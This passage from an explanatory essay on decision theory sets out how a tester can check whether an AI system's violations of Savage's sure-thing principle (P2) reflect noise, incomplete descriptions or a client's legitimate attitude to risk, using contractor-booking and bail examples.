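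This reasoning is coherent, but it relies on something nobody can observe, since no suspect is both released and given bail. The records would be the same if bail never caused a rearrest and prevented one for about 2.4% of people, and then the same judge should require bail. Koch and colleagues note that only a limited class of counterfactual utilities avoids this problem. An AI system that appeals to such a duty should have to state what it assumes about the unobserved results.

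The number of decisions also matters. A system that books repairs for hundreds of associations and applies Rhoda's caution to each booking separately could turn down hundreds of risks that would be worth taking together. Whoever deploys it should decide whether the caution applies to each client or to the total. Clients who bear their own losses have good reason to want it applied individually.

### A few questions to ask

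When a subject's answers violate P2, the tester can go through these questions in order:

1. **Is the reversal real?** It should survive repetition, new wording and a change in the order of the options, and the choice must not influence the event. If it doesn't survive, the tester has found noise or a badly designed question.
2. **Does it disappear when the subject supposes that the relevant event has happened?** If so, and if noise can't explain the change, the subject probably failed to apply its own preference, as Ana did.
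3. **Do the "same" consequences really differ for the people affected?** The tester should look for evidence other than the disputed choices, then write the difference into the question and ask again.
4. **Would the people affected, or whoever is responsible for them, keep both choices after seeing them side by side with the arguments?** If so, the violation reflects an attitude to risk that they are entitled to. The tester should record it and check that the system applies it consistently.
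5. **Did anyone instruct the system to use a different standard?** If its instructions were to maximise the average number of repairs, a violation is a fault even if the choices would be reasonable for someone else. Helzner treats expected utility in this way when he evaluates language models, as a standard that the evaluator states openly and not as the only correct one.

Suppose a model books Alder when the association's crew will repair 50 homes if the ticket is between 12 and 100, and Birch when those homes would stay cold. It makes the same choices in every order and wording, even when asked to suppose that the ticket is between 1 and 11. This is Ben's pattern, so the model hasn't simply failed to think the problem through.

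The third question may still reveal a good reason for switching. Alder with the crew is the only case in which the association can promise today that 50 homes will have heating this winter, which lets tenants plan ahead. The original question left this benefit out, so the tester should add that the association will announce nothing until the repairs are finished. If the model now books the same contractor both times, the description was incomplete and the model was right to treat the cases differently. If it still switches, the tester should show both bookings to the association. If the association wants to keep them, the model has followed its client's attitude to risk. If the association calls one of them a mistake, the tester also needs to ask which one.
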